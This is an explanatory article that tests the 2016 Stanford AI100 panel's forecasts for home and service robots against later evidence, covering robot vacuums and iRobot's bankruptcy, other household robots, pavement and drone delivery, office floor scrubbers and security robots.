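# Stanford's 2016 AI100 forecast for home and service robots by 2030

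## What the 2016 panel predicted about robots in homes and services

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that assesses the progress and effects of AI every five years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), presents a panel of seventeen experts' views on how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. The chapter "Home/Service Robots", about a page and a half long, covers robots that clean, carry and guard. The panel expected these robots to become more useful but remain limited to narrow jobs, because reliable hardware is difficult and expensive to build.

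A service robot does useful tasks for people outside factory production. Makers sell consumer service robots to households and professional ones to organisations. A special-purpose robot does one task or a few closely related ones, such as vacuuming and mopping floors. A general-purpose home robot would do many unrelated chores, whatever its shape. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. Autonomy is the extent to which a robot completes a task without a person controlling or rescuing it. For example, a delivery robot that drives itself along a pavement but needs a remote operator at a blocked crossing is partly autonomous.

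### The panel and its brief

AI100 grew out of a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz convened as president of the field's main scholarly association. The panel's questions proved too large for one study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. A standing committee recruits a new panel for each report. It chose Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin to chair the first, which began work in the autumn of 2015.

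The committee considered surveying AI by subfield or by technology, but chose to focus on life in 2030 because the uses of AI affect one another and depend on other changes in society. It chose large cities because most people live in them, and North American ones because cities around the world differ too much for a single panel to cover. The forecast therefore applies to cities such as Toronto and Cleveland, and a robot at work in Shanghai or Seoul shows what the technology can do but not whether the forecast was right. The committee also hoped that later readers would learn from the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded.

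Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the panel, had an unusually direct stake in the robot chapter. He had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and by 2016 was at Rethink Robotics, which sold robots with arms to factories and laboratories. Few people had more experience of selling robots to households, but the chapter cannot be treated as his personal view because all seventeen panelists share authorship of the report.

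### What the panel wrote

The panel opened the chapter with disappointment that, although robots had entered people's homes over the previous fifteen years, the variety of jobs they did there had grown slowly. Robot vacuums were the one large success, with sixteen million Roombas in use or sold by 2016, and newer models could map a house as they cleaned it. The many other home robots people had expected never arrived. Brooks had once been hopeful, writing in *Hope on the horizon*, a short piece from his years as a professor at MIT, that the millions of robots then cleaning American floors were the lead-up to "a classic hockey-stick growth curve".

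The panel gave several reasons for the slow growth. Robot vacuums work only on flat areas, while real homes have single steps and staircases, and researchers had done very little work on moving robots around real homes. Hardware was hard to build. Software for labelling images and recognising objects in three dimensions was common at AI conferences but had been in product development for only a few years. The panel also saw few applications that people wanted enough to buy. In the forecast itself, however, the panel left out weak demand and blamed only "technical constraints and the high costs of reliable mechanical devices" for keeping commercial uses narrow.

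Even so, the panel thought the next fifteen years would go better than the last, and it named five developments that would help:

- Phone-chip makers were packing many processor cores and specialised circuits into cheap modules, so that an inexpensive robot could run much more AI on board.
- Cloud computing would let makers pool data from many homes, train software on it and send the improvements to robots already in use.
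- Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had greatly improved speech understanding and image labelling, which would help robots deal with the people they lived among.
- Video-game hardware had made 3D sensors cheap, and thousands of researchers were writing software for them.
- Low-cost, safe robot arms had reached hundreds of research laboratories in the previous three years. They had set off new research on manipulation, meaning the grasping, moving and using of objects, which would become applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025".

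The panel didn't name the makers of these arms, but Rethink's machines fit the description, so Brooks was partly forecasting the effects of his own products. In the report's overview, the panel repeated the points about chips, cloud learning, sensors and speech but left out the arms, perhaps because it gave them less weight.

Four of the five developments concern computing or sensing, and only the arms are mechanical. However, the panel warned readers not to underestimate how hard it is to make reliable, market-ready hardware, and compared home robots with self-driving cars on this point. Much of the forecast therefore depends on how far better software and cheaper electronics can make up for machinery that improves slowly.

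The panel predicted that cleaning robots would be used in offices. It described household vacuums as already in use, so their sales after 2016 cannot by themselves confirm that prediction. The panel expected speech recognition to make home robots easier to interact with, and did not expect communication difficulties to hold back the home market. It noted that more than half a dozen startups were already working on home robots, mainly on their social side. Its overview listed smooth interaction with human experts as a challenge for healthcare and education, and safe, reliable hardware as a challenge for transport and service robots.

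### Turning the chapter into tests

The chapter's forecast contains no sales figures, market shares or probabilities. Its wording supports four claims, but readers have to decide what would count against each. The tests below are one reasonable way to do that.

| The panel's claim | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose robots will deliver packages, clean offices and enhance security. | By 2030, organisations in ordinary North American cities do not routinely use robots for these jobs. Each job gets its own score. |
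| Technical constraints and the cost of reliable mechanical devices will keep commercial uses narrow for the foreseeable future. | A robot that does several unrelated chores unaided sells in numbers comparable to robot vacuums. |
| Home robots will become safer, more reliable and more useful. | Home robots on sale cause as much harm, need rescue as often, or do as little work as those of 2016. |
| Research on robot arms will become applicable in the home, perhaps around 2025. | By about 2026, no robot arm can do useful chores unaided in homes that its developers did not prepare. |

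The main difficulty in judging the forecast for deliveries, offices and security is scale. The panel was describing a typical city, so the robots have to be part of ordinary business in many places, beyond a few trial districts. If one robot in one city were enough, the forecast would be almost impossible to fail. Delivery robots with remote operators count, because the panel's transport chapter expected both self-driving and "remotely controlled" delivery vehicles. They show less technical progress than robots that work alone, however, so a fair score should record how much help people give. The panel's executive summary sets a harder standard for deliveries than the robot chapter does, because it looked forward to robots that could climb the stairs to the front door.

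The claim about narrow uses is the boldest of the four, because a single successful product could overturn it. Sixteen million Roombas in the fourteen years to 2016 is a little over a million a year, so "comparable" means roughly that rate. A vacuum that also mops would not count against the claim, because the two jobs are closely related. Neither would a laundry robot that a worker controls remotely. The panel's explanation needs checking as well as its prediction. If general-purpose robots became cheap and dependable but households still did not want them, the market would stay narrow for a reason the panel left out of its forecast. "The foreseeable future" has no end date, but the report looks to 2030, so the claim should hold at least until then.

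The claim that home robots will improve is much weaker. The panel wrote only that advances "promise to increase" their safe and reliable use and their utility, and almost any product improves over fourteen years. Requiring progress on safety, reliability and usefulness together makes the claim a little harder to satisfy. Higher sales alone would not show that it came true, because robots can become cheaper and more popular while still getting stuck under furniture.

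"Applicable in the home" is the most ambiguous phrase in the chapter. It could mean that a research robot works in real houses, that a company sells one, or that such robots are common. The test in the table uses the first and weakest meaning, because the panel was writing about research and hedged its date twice, with "perhaps" and "around". A product on sale would be stronger evidence if the robot does the work itself. The claim is also the only one of the four with a date before 2030, so it is the only one due by December 2026.

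### Later AI100 reports

Later AI100 panels have added little on home robots. Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021), in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, compared the second report with the first. They repeated the 2016 point about safe and reliable hardware for service robotics and discussed the social and ethical harms of AI, but made no new forecast for the home. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Its twelve main takeaways, listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, range from generative AI and investment to warfare and governance, and none concerns robots in homes.

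### Forecasts with dates

Brooks made firmer predictions outside AI100. On 1 January 2018, sixteen months after the first report, he published *My Dated Predictions*, a list he promised to review every year until 2050. Most entries give a date in the form "no earlier than". One covers a robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. The 2016 chapter had also described steps and stairs as an obstacle. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The robot would only have to move around the house, without picking anything up.

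In other entries, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040. This is compatible with the panel's "perhaps around 2025", since research can work in a few homes years before anyone can buy a good robot hand, but it shows how long he thought that gap might be. He expected that before 2028 no deployed robot would be able to carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door, or help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed.

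Brooks has grown more pessimistic in scoring his predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that no suitable robot had yet crossed a cluttered home and dealt with even a single step. He credited Amazon's Astro and a vacuum from Matic with navigating indoors, though neither can handle steps. By mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still saw no laboratory demonstration and judged his 2030 and 2035 product dates to be "in real danger". He objected that the homes in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in the way.

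These scores need some care, because only an early arrival can prove a "no earlier than" date wrong. If the robot never comes, the prediction still stands. When Brooks calls his product dates endangered, he means that they now look too optimistic as a guide to when the robots will arrive. He also judges his own predictions. He excludes small four-legged robots, some of the likeliest candidates for climbing a step, because he considers them unsafe around children and useless for anything except scrambling about. That is a sensible requirement for a household product, but it is stricter than the wording of the 2018 prediction, which requires only that the robot get around.

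## Robot vacuum cleaners and other single-task household robots

The first commercial home robot was the Trilobite, a vacuum cleaner that Electrolux launched in 2001. It could avoid obstacles and navigate a little. A year later, iRobot introduced the Roomba, which sold for a tenth of the price and had only 512 bytes of working memory. The AI100 panel considered stopping at the top of the stairs the most intelligent thing the early Roomba did.

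### How a robot vacuum finds its way

The first Roomba navigated without a map, using simple rules that linked sensor readings directly to movements. When its bumper hit a chair leg, it backed up, turned and drove on. When a sensor underneath stopped detecting the floor, it backed away from the edge. Enough passes would cover most of a room, but the robot crossed some patches many times, missed others and could not detect when it had finished. Its 512 bytes of memory were also too small for a map. Dividing a 50-square-metre floor into 10-centimetre squares gives 5,000 squares, and the memory could hold only 4,096 yes-or-no entries, even with nothing else stored.

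Later robots use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which means building a map while tracking one's place in it. The difficulty is that the robot needs a map to work out where it is, and needs to know where it is to draw the map. It gets round this by improving both a little at a time:

1. The robot estimates how far it has moved from the turning of its wheels. This estimate drifts, because wheels slip, especially on carpet.
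2. It compares what its sensors now detect with the part of the map it has already drawn.
3. It uses any mismatch to correct both its position and the map.
4. When it comes back to a place it mapped earlier, it removes the error that built up on the way round.

With a map, the robot can clean in rows and go back for the parts it missed. The Roomba 980, described in TWICE's *Robotics/Unmanned Systems (Home Care): iRobot Roomba 980*, did this with a camera. It cleaned for up to two hours, drove to its dock to recharge, and resumed until it had covered a whole floor of the home. The panel pointed out that camera-based SLAM had existed for twenty years before it reached vacuums. It reached them once a cheap appliance could carry a processor powerful enough to run it.

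Many newer vacuums use lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to walls and furniture all around the robot. These measurements give an outline of the room at true scale, and lidar also works in the dark because it supplies its own light. *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025), from the market-research firm IDC, describes camera-based mapping as less consistent in real homes and lighting.

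A laser that scans above floor level can miss a sock or a phone cable. Makers add a forward-facing camera to detect these, with a neural network trained on labelled pictures of cables, socks and pet mess. The robot can then keep well away from a cable while cleaning close to a chair leg. Mapping and recognition are separate jobs, and a robot may be good at only one of them.

A self-emptying dock sucks dust out of the robot's small bin into a larger container, so the owner empties dust less often. Some docks also wash the robot's mop. These mechanical improvements require little AI, but they remove work that the early Roombas left to their owners.

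Four of the five developments that the panel expected to help have played some part in robot vacuums. Cheap chips run the mapping software, robots use deep learning to recognise obstacles, and cloud connections let makers update robots that people already own. Cheap sensors helped too. The panel had pointed to 3D sensors from video games, but vacuum makers relied heavily on lidar. The fifth, low-cost robot arms, has contributed almost nothing to the ordinary vacuum.

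How often the newer robots still need rescuing is harder to determine. In late 2025 IDC expected makers to start competing on floor coverage, cleaning time and the number of runs completed each week without a failure. A longer list of features can't show whether home robots have become more reliable, as the panel claimed they would. The number of failure-free runs would test that claim directly, provided that someone other than the makers counted them.

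### How many people buy them

Makers shipped 32.72 million home cleaning robots worldwide in 2025, up 20.1% from 2024, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of them, or about 24 million, were vacuums. That one-year total is about 1.5 times the 16 million Roombas the panel counted for the fourteen years to 2016.

Growth continued in 2026. Makers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums worth $3.89 billion from April to June, according to IDC figures in 中金在线's *IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026). That is about $493 each before tax. Five Chinese companies, Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova, shipped 75% of them, and Roborock alone shipped 23.7%, according to 박's *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (2026).

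The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives a similar figure for a wider category, with almost 34.2 million consumer service robots sold in 2025, up 37%. The federation surveyed 238 suppliers of service robots and did not scale the results up to the whole industry. It strongly discourages comparisons between editions because the suppliers in the sample change every year, so its annual reports can't be reliably combined into a ten-year trend.

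These figures are worldwide, while the panel was forecasting life in North American cities. Shipments have grown fastest elsewhere. IDC found that robot vacuum shipments rose in 2025 by 95.6% in the Middle East and Africa and by 40.3% in Central and Eastern Europe. In the second quarter of 2026, European shipments rose by 64%. Shipments also differ from ownership, because some buyers are replacing an old machine. A record year for the industry therefore does not show how many homes in Toronto or Cleveland have a robot vacuum, though it does show that the product is now an ordinary household appliance in much of the world.

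### Why iRobot went bankrupt

iRobot's own sales also grew after 2016. Bondoro's *iRobot*, a summary of the company's bankruptcy case, puts its sales since 2002 at over 50 million consumer robots. With the panel's sixteen million as the starting point, the averages are:

- **2002 to September 2016:** 16 million ÷ 14 years = about 1.1 million a year.
- **September 2016 to December 2025:** (50 million − 16 million) ÷ 9.25 years = about 3.7 million a year.

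The second average is rough because the 50 million includes iRobot's other consumer robots, such as its floor mops. The starting point is also uncertain. Two months after the panel's report, Fortune (2016) put Roomba sales at over 14 million, which would lower the first average to about 1 million and raise the second to about 4 million. Neither problem changes the conclusion that annual Roomba sales rose, because they would have stayed flat only if about 23 million of the 34 million later robots were not Roombas.

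iRobot failed because its rivals grew much faster. At its peak it held more than 80% of the world market, according to Jiemian's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*. By the first quarter of 2025 it was fifth, with 9.3%, as IDC (2025) found, and it dropped out of the top five later that year.

iRobot's technology had fallen behind. The company kept to camera-based navigation while Roborock and other Chinese companies adopted lidar, and it released its first combined vacuum and mop in 2022, more than five years after its competitors. Jiemian adds that iRobot's best models still cost over $1,000, roughly three times as much as comparable Chinese ones. In 2016 its chief executive, Colin Angle, had called the company's lead "easily defensible" because it had worked on the problem for so long and made nothing but home cleaning robots. That year it also shed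 its defence and security division, which left home robots as its only business.

A sale to Amazon might have saved iRobot. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for about $1.7 billion, but the deal collapsed after regulators in the United States and Europe examined it. Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles" and paid a $94 million termination fee, as WBUR (2025) reported. iRobot then had to refinance its debts and pay new American tariffs as competition increased. Its last talks with possible buyers had broken down by October 2025.

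In December 2025 iRobot filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court process that lets a company keep trading while it reorganises its debts. It had already agreed to hand control to Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that made most of its robots and had become its main lender. Bloomberg's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported that the plan would wipe out the existing shares. iRobot has continued to sell robots under its new owner.

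iRobot's bankruptcy is poor evidence that households had lost interest in robot vacuums, since world shipments rose by 18.7% in the first nine months of 2025. It does show how hard it is to make money from home robots even when people want them, and other manufacturers have also struggled. 류 (2026) reported in *성장 격차 벌어지는 글로벌 '로청' 시장…3Q 로보락 홀로 매출·이익 30%↑* that in the third quarter of 2026 Roborock's revenue and profit both rose by about a third, while Ecovacs sold more but earned much less, and Dreame began restructuring. Roborock, the most successful of the three, kept about 8.5% of its revenue as profit.

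### Steps, stairs and arms

Most robot vacuums on sale are still confined to flat areas, as they were in 2016. IDC expected 2026 models to cross taller thresholds, such as the raised strip in a doorway, and to fit under lower furniture. These changes let a robot reach more of one floor, but the owner of a two-storey house still has to carry it upstairs or buy a second one.

Manufacturers have begun developing robot vacuums that can handle stairs. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Roborock demonstrated the Saros Rover, which climbs stairs on two wheeled legs and cleans them as it goes. The company gave no price or sale date at the time. A clear staircase at a demonstration is also easier to clean than one in an ordinary home, where there may be shoes on the steps or a child coming down.

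In 2025 Roborock began selling the Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with a folding arm that picks up light objects such as socks and moves them out of the way. It cost about $2,600 in the United States, more than five times the average price of a robot vacuum in 2026. The arm can lift at most about 300 grams, enough for a slipper but not a full schoolbag.

This product is relevant to the panel's claim about robot arms in the home by around 2025. A robot that clears socks from the floor of a house its developers have never seen would satisfy the weakest reading of that claim, provided it succeeds often enough that the owner doesn't have to tidy up first. Its sale date alone does not establish that it is this reliable. The arm is also only weak evidence against the panel's claim that commercial uses will stay narrow, because picking up socks before vacuuming is part of the same job.

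### What else households will buy

Sales of other cleaning and gardening robots suggest that demand is stronger now than when the panel complained it was weak. The table uses the same IDC data for the second quarter of 2026 as 中金在线. The growth rate for vacuums is calculated from the overall total and the other three categories.

| Household robot | World shipments, April–June 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
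|---|---|---|
| Vacuums | 7.885 million | about +22% |
| Pool cleaners | 1.533 million | −6.3% |
| Lawn mowers | 939,000 | +59.7% |
| Window cleaners | 847,000 | +59.8% |

Robot lawn mowers are the most striking case because they are expensive, at an average of $1,431. Older models needed the owner to lay a wire around the lawn to keep the robot inside. Newer ones find the boundary with precise satellite positioning, cameras or lidar. IDC found that shipments of wire-free mowers rose 182.4% in 2025, to 1.32 million, while shipments of the older type fell 10.1%. People evidently wanted robot mowers, and more of them bought one once it was easy to install.

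Window-cleaning robots have benefited from high-rise living in China and from the cost and danger of having a person do the job. Pool robots sold less well in the spring of 2026, partly because many pool owners had bought one during the pandemic and did not yet need a replacement.

However, these products add less variety than their sales suggest. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), which appeared in the same month as the panel's report, already described pool cleaners, vacuums and lawn mowers as a maturing market. Most growth since then has come from old ideas that finally work well enough. The four machines do much the same job, moving a tool across a bounded surface until they have covered it. A missed patch does little harm, and the robot never has to grasp anything. Companies have found more surfaces to clean or trim, but households still do not buy comparable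 numbers of robots for cooking, laundry or putting things away.

Social robots, which are built for conversation, company or home monitoring, have done much worse. At the end of 2016 The Robot Report noted repeated delays to Jibo, a talking tabletop robot from a company founded by the MIT researcher Cynthia Breazeal. Another social robot, Buddy, was just beginning to ship. Jibo reached customers in 2017 at $899. By the end of 2018 the company had sold its assets, and in 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that Jibo's servers would shut down.

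Amazon's Astro had far more funding. Amazon introduced the robot in 2021 as a wheeled home assistant with a screen and a camera on a telescopic mast, and sold it only by invitation, at first for $999. In late 2023 it launched a version to patrol small businesses, then withdrew it in 2024 and disabled the units it had sold. Even Brooks acknowledged that Astro could find its way around a house, so navigation was not the obvious obstacle. It could carry a drink between rooms, but someone had to put the drink on it. Invitation-only sales make it impossible to know how many people would have bought one, though Amazon had little reason to restrict a product it expected to sell in the millions.

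Weak demand explains these failures better than costly hardware does. Jibo was easier to build than a robot with arms or wheels, but smart speakers could already answer questions and play music for much less money, so better hardware would not have given people a strong reason to buy it. Robot mowers and window cleaners sell because they do a chore the owner would otherwise have to do or pay for.

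### Cameras in the home

When discussing social robots, the AI100 panel warned that home robots might create new privacy issues, but one of the best-documented leaks came from robot vacuums. In December 2022, the journalist Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that workers had posted private pictures taken by Roombas to closed groups on Facebook and other sites. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet.

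Test versions of the Roomba J7 took the leaked pictures in 2020. iRobot sent them to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label images for training AI, and contract workers in Venezuela posted some of them online. iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures, but said the robots were modified development models that it did not sell, and that the people in the homes were employees or paid volunteers who had agreed to share video. The leak is not evidence that an ordinary customer's Roomba was sending pictures to strangers.

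The J7 leak exposes a drawback of training software on data from many homes, which the panel had listed as an advantage. A vacuum learns to avoid a sock from pictures of real floors, and somebody has to look at those pictures to mark where the sock is. The people who agreed to record their homes for iRobot may not have realised that this person could be a contractor on another continent. After the Picea takeover, iRobot assured customers in the EU and Britain that its new structure included strong safeguards for their data. The J7 pictures leaked through a supplier, so such safeguards have to cover the companies that handle the data as well as the brand's owner.

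## Robots that deliver packages, clean offices and guard buildings

By December 2026, North American organisations used robots for all three jobs the panel listed. Thousands of machines carried orders along pavements, robotic scrubbers washed the floors of large buildings, and far fewer robots patrolled car parks and lobbies. Delivery has changed the most since 2016, although most of the orders robots carry are meals and groceries rather than the packages the panel predicted.

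### How a pavement robot makes a delivery

A pavement delivery robot is a wheeled box with a locking lid, often about the size of a large cooler. The robots need a map before a service opens. Coco Robotics, a Californian company, drives its fleet around a new city for about a week to record pavements, ramps and obstacles such as poles, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026).

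When an order comes in, a robot drives to the restaurant or shop, where a worker puts the food inside. The robot then follows a planned route, using its cameras and other sensors to avoid people and decide when to cross roads. The customer comes out to meet it and unlocks the lid with a phone.

When the software cannot handle a situation, such as roadworks blocking the pavement, the robot requests help from a remote operator. Starship Technologies, the largest pavement robot company, describes its robots as 99% autonomous in *The Undisputed #1 Leader*. That figure could refer to time, distance or deliveries, and a robot that needs help for 1% of its driving time might still need it on a large share of its trips. Coco relied on remote drivers for years and did not launch a model meant to work without them until February 2026.

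Robots also need people nearby. Musa (2026) reports in *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* that workers at Coco's British contractor take the robots out every morning and bring them back every night. They also swap batteries, clean the food compartments and rescue robots that get stuck.

### The pavement fleets

| Company | Robots | Completed deliveries | Places | Main cargo |
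|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | More than 3,000 | More than 10 million | Over 300 locations in eight countries | Groceries and takeaway meals |
| Serve Robotics | More than 2,000 deployed, 792 active on an average day | At least tens of thousands | US cities including Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and Miami | Restaurant meals |
| Coco | More than 1,000 built | More than 500,000 | US cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Miami, and London | Meals and groceries |

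The number of robots a company has built can be a poor guide to how much work they do. Serve Robotics (2026) reports 792 active robots for April to June, including indoor robots that work in hospitals. These were fewer than 40% of the robots Serve had deployed. In November 2025, Coco planned to add 10,000 robots across the United States in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), but a year later it had built little more than 1,000 in total.

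Starship's ten million deliveries are also weaker evidence for the panel's forecast than they first appear, because its American business grew on university campuses, which have wide paths, little traffic and thousands of students close together. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would leave those campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and hot-food delivery in European and American cities. City delivery is closer to what the panel predicted, but the company had not yet named its new American grocery partners. Its best results are in Finland, where it claims to make about one in five grocery deliveries.

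### Whether robot delivery is getting cheaper

Starship claims that a robot delivery already costs $3–4 less than one by a human rider, and it aims for about $1 per delivery in the long term, according to *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). It has had a similar target for a decade. *Delivery Robots Are Coming to These Four Cities in July* (Addady, 2016) reported a goal of £1 per delivery, with one person eventually overseeing 100 robots. In June 2026 the company said it was close to bringing the cost below £1 (Stenlund, 2026, *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*). Starship also cites Barclays research suggesting that delivery platforms could gain $16 billion a year in profit, but that is an estimate of what cheap robots would be worth, not evidence that Starship's robots are cheap.

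Serve's accounts provide a better check, because it is listed on the stock market and has to publish them. They are discouraging. Between April and June 2026 it earned $3.2 million and spent $12.0 million on providing its services, before research and office costs. With 792 robots active over 91 days, the averages are:

- **Revenue:** $3.24 million ÷ (792 × 91) = about $45 per active robot per day.
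- **Direct cost:** $12.02 million ÷ (792 × 91) = about $167 per active robot per day.

Nearly half of Serve's food-delivery revenue came from advertising, so customers and restaurants paid for even less of the cost than these averages suggest.

The cost of the robots themselves accounts for less than half of this loss. Serve recorded $3.7 million of depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment losing value, across the whole company that quarter. Even if all of it was for the robots, more than $8 million of the direct cost came from something else. In Serve's case, the cost of running the robots and the shortage of orders matter more than the expensive hardware the panel blamed.

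A dispute with Uber made the shortage worse. Serve's deliveries through Uber fell in the second quarter for the first time in 17 quarters, according to 中财网's *优步清仓Serve全部股权 送货机器人合作终止* (2026). 張 (2026) reported in *震撼彈！Uber全面撤資外送機器人新創Serve，背後策略引發關注* that Uber was unhappy with how reliably the robots worked in new cities, while Serve complained that Uber did not always show customers accurate arrival times. Uber sold all its Serve shares, and Serve does not plan to renew their contract when it ends in early 2027.

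Serve has since signed up Grubhub, a food-delivery company, and its revenue from DoorDash, another delivery platform, rose by nearly 50% in the second quarter. More orders would spread its fixed costs over more trips, but so far they have not come in fast enough. Sanders (2026), in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*, put third-quarter revenue at $2.83 million, lower than in the second quarter.

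### Accidents and city rules

Starship's robots cross roads more than 125,000 times a day. At that rate, a mistake that happened once in a million crossings would occur about every eight days.

On 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and the bus hit the robot. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The robot was small and slow, but it caused injuries by making the bus stop suddenly. Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up.

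More often, the robots are a nuisance. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) shows several Coco robots clustered on a pavement in Chicago after what the company called a deployment error. A blocked pavement is a particular problem for wheelchair users and people with pushchairs.

City governments can stop a delivery robot service even if the technology works. San Francisco has restricted delivery robots and Toronto has taken them off its pavements, according to וולמן (2026), in *שליחות קטלנית 2026*. Other American cities are considering whether to require data from the operators or charge them for using the pavement (Next City, *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, 2026). Fees could pay for wider and smoother pavements, but they would also add to the cost of each delivery.

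### Delivery by drone

Drones avoid pavements. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, flies small aircraft from Walmart car parks. They take off vertically and cruise on fixed wings, which uses less power. The drone picks up a small bag or box with a hook on a tether, flies to the customer's home and lowers the order onto the lawn. Wing's main model carries up to 2.5 pounds (1.1 kg) and a newer one up to 5 pounds, according to techyes' *Wing walmart drone delivery expansion 2027*.

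Walmart's drone service, which delivers forgotten groceries, cold medicine and other small household items, is growing quickly. Walmart (2025) reported that the company and its partners had made over 150,000 drone deliveries by June 2025, and Walmart (2026) put the total at more than a million by the end of May 2026. By then the service ran from 66 stores in four states, according to *Walmart Completes Over 1 Million Drone Deliveries* (2026), and Wing and Walmart planned to reach more than 270 locations by 2027.

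Zipline, another of Walmart's partners, had completed two million commercial deliveries by January 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). That total is worldwide and includes the medical deliveries the company started with.

Amazon's Prime Air matches the panel's prediction most closely, because it carries Amazon's own packages, but it has grown slowly. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, suggested in 2013 that drone delivery could arrive in four or five years, and the company later set a target of 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the 2020s. In October 2025, Amazon paused flights in part of Arizona after two of its drones hit a crane.

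Aviation rules limit drones more than city permits do. A drone has to fly beyond its operator's line of sight to serve an area several miles wide. American regulators approved early services of this kind one at a time, and in August 2025 they proposed a standard set of rules. Fortune (2025) judged that widespread drone delivery was probably still several years away for technical and regulatory reasons. Housing also limits delivery, because a drone can easily lower a bag into a suburban garden, but a resident on the twelfth floor may have nowhere to receive it.

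### Robots that climb to the front door

The panel hoped for robots that could climb the stairs to the front door, but customers still have to take the stairs themselves to collect deliveries from pavement robots. Jones noted that even Coco's newest model, built to handle snow and ice, would need legs to climb the snow piled up on New York's pavements.

Several companies have tried to build delivery robots that can climb steps. FedEx introduced Roxo, a wheeled robot that could do so, in 2019 and tested it in American cities, but ended the project in 2022. In 2025 the Swiss company Rivr began a small trial in Austin, Texas, using a four-legged robot with wheels for feet to carry parcels from a van to the door. *Robot delivery dog dumps hot steaming packages on your doorstep* (Borrás, 2026) describes another four-legged model, R-dog, whose makers hope it will replace gig workers.

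These machines show that a robot can climb to a front door, but not that it can do so cheaply at thousands of different houses. A van driver can already carry a parcel up the steps in a few seconds, so a robot that rides in the same van has to save enough of the driver's time to cover its cost. The economic case for the robot would be stronger if the van also drove itself.

### How small the share of deliveries is

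A generous estimate for one year counts all of Starship's deliveries worldwide, all of Walmart's drone deliveries and everything Coco has delivered since 2020:

- **Starship, 2025:** 9.6 million − 7.1 million = 2.5 million, from the running totals published by Starship Technologies.
- **Walmart drones, June 2025 to May 2026:** about 0.85 million.
- **Coco, all years:** about 0.5 million.

These add up to 3.85 million. Rounding up to 5 million allows for Serve and other American drone services. The shipping company Pitney Bowes put US parcel volume at about 22.4 billion in 2024. The robot share is therefore 0.022% (5 million ÷ 22.4 billion), or about one robot delivery for every 4,500 parcels. Even if robots made a hundred times as many deliveries, their share would be about 2%.

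This comparison mixes two kinds of delivery. Most parcels are goods that travel through warehouses and sorting centres, while most delivery robots carry a meal or some groceries a mile or two from a local shop, so the robots' share of actual parcels must be even smaller than 0.022%. Meals are a fairer comparison, and robots have made more progress delivering them than parcels. DoorDash alone handled about 2.6 billion orders in 2024, so 5 million robot deliveries would equal about 0.2% of its business.

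### Cleaning offices

Robotic floor scrubbers do a similar job to household robots that vacuum and mop, but they are much larger. They spread water and detergent, scrub the floor with rotating brushes, and suck up the dirty water. Some models plan their own route from a map. With others, a worker drives the route once and the robot repeats it, steering round anyone in the way. If something blocks the robot, it stops and alerts staff.

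Robotic floor scrubbers leave much of an office cleaner's work to people, who still have to clean toilets, wipe desks, empty bins, wash stairs and move the chairs that block the machine. This helps to explain why large shops were early customers. In 2019 Walmart planned to have robotic scrubbers in 1,860 of its American stores, where the aisles are long, wide and mostly clear.

The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 25,000 professional cleaning robots sold worldwide in 2024, 34% more than in 2023. That is about one for every thousand household robot vacuums shipped in 2025, though a commercial machine cleans far more floor. The total includes robots for shops, airports and hospitals, so it doesn't measure how many offices use them. The United States alone has about 2.4 million janitors and building cleaners.

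The panel's explanation fits well here. A scrubber costs far more than a household vacuum and pays for itself only if it has plenty of open floor to clean. A small office with carpets and crowded desks gives it too little to clean, and a robot that could also clean the toilets would need arms.

### Guarding buildings

The best-known American patrol robot is the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. It is about five feet tall, weighs around 400 pounds and drives round a mapped area on wheels. It records video, can read number plates and lets a passer-by speak to a human guard. It cannot climb stairs or detain anyone, so it mainly deters people and alerts guards to trouble.

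New York's police began testing a security robot in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. The city leased it for about $9 an hour, well below the minimum wage, but police officers had to accompany it, which removed most of the saving. It also could not use the stairs. The police stopped using it within a few months.

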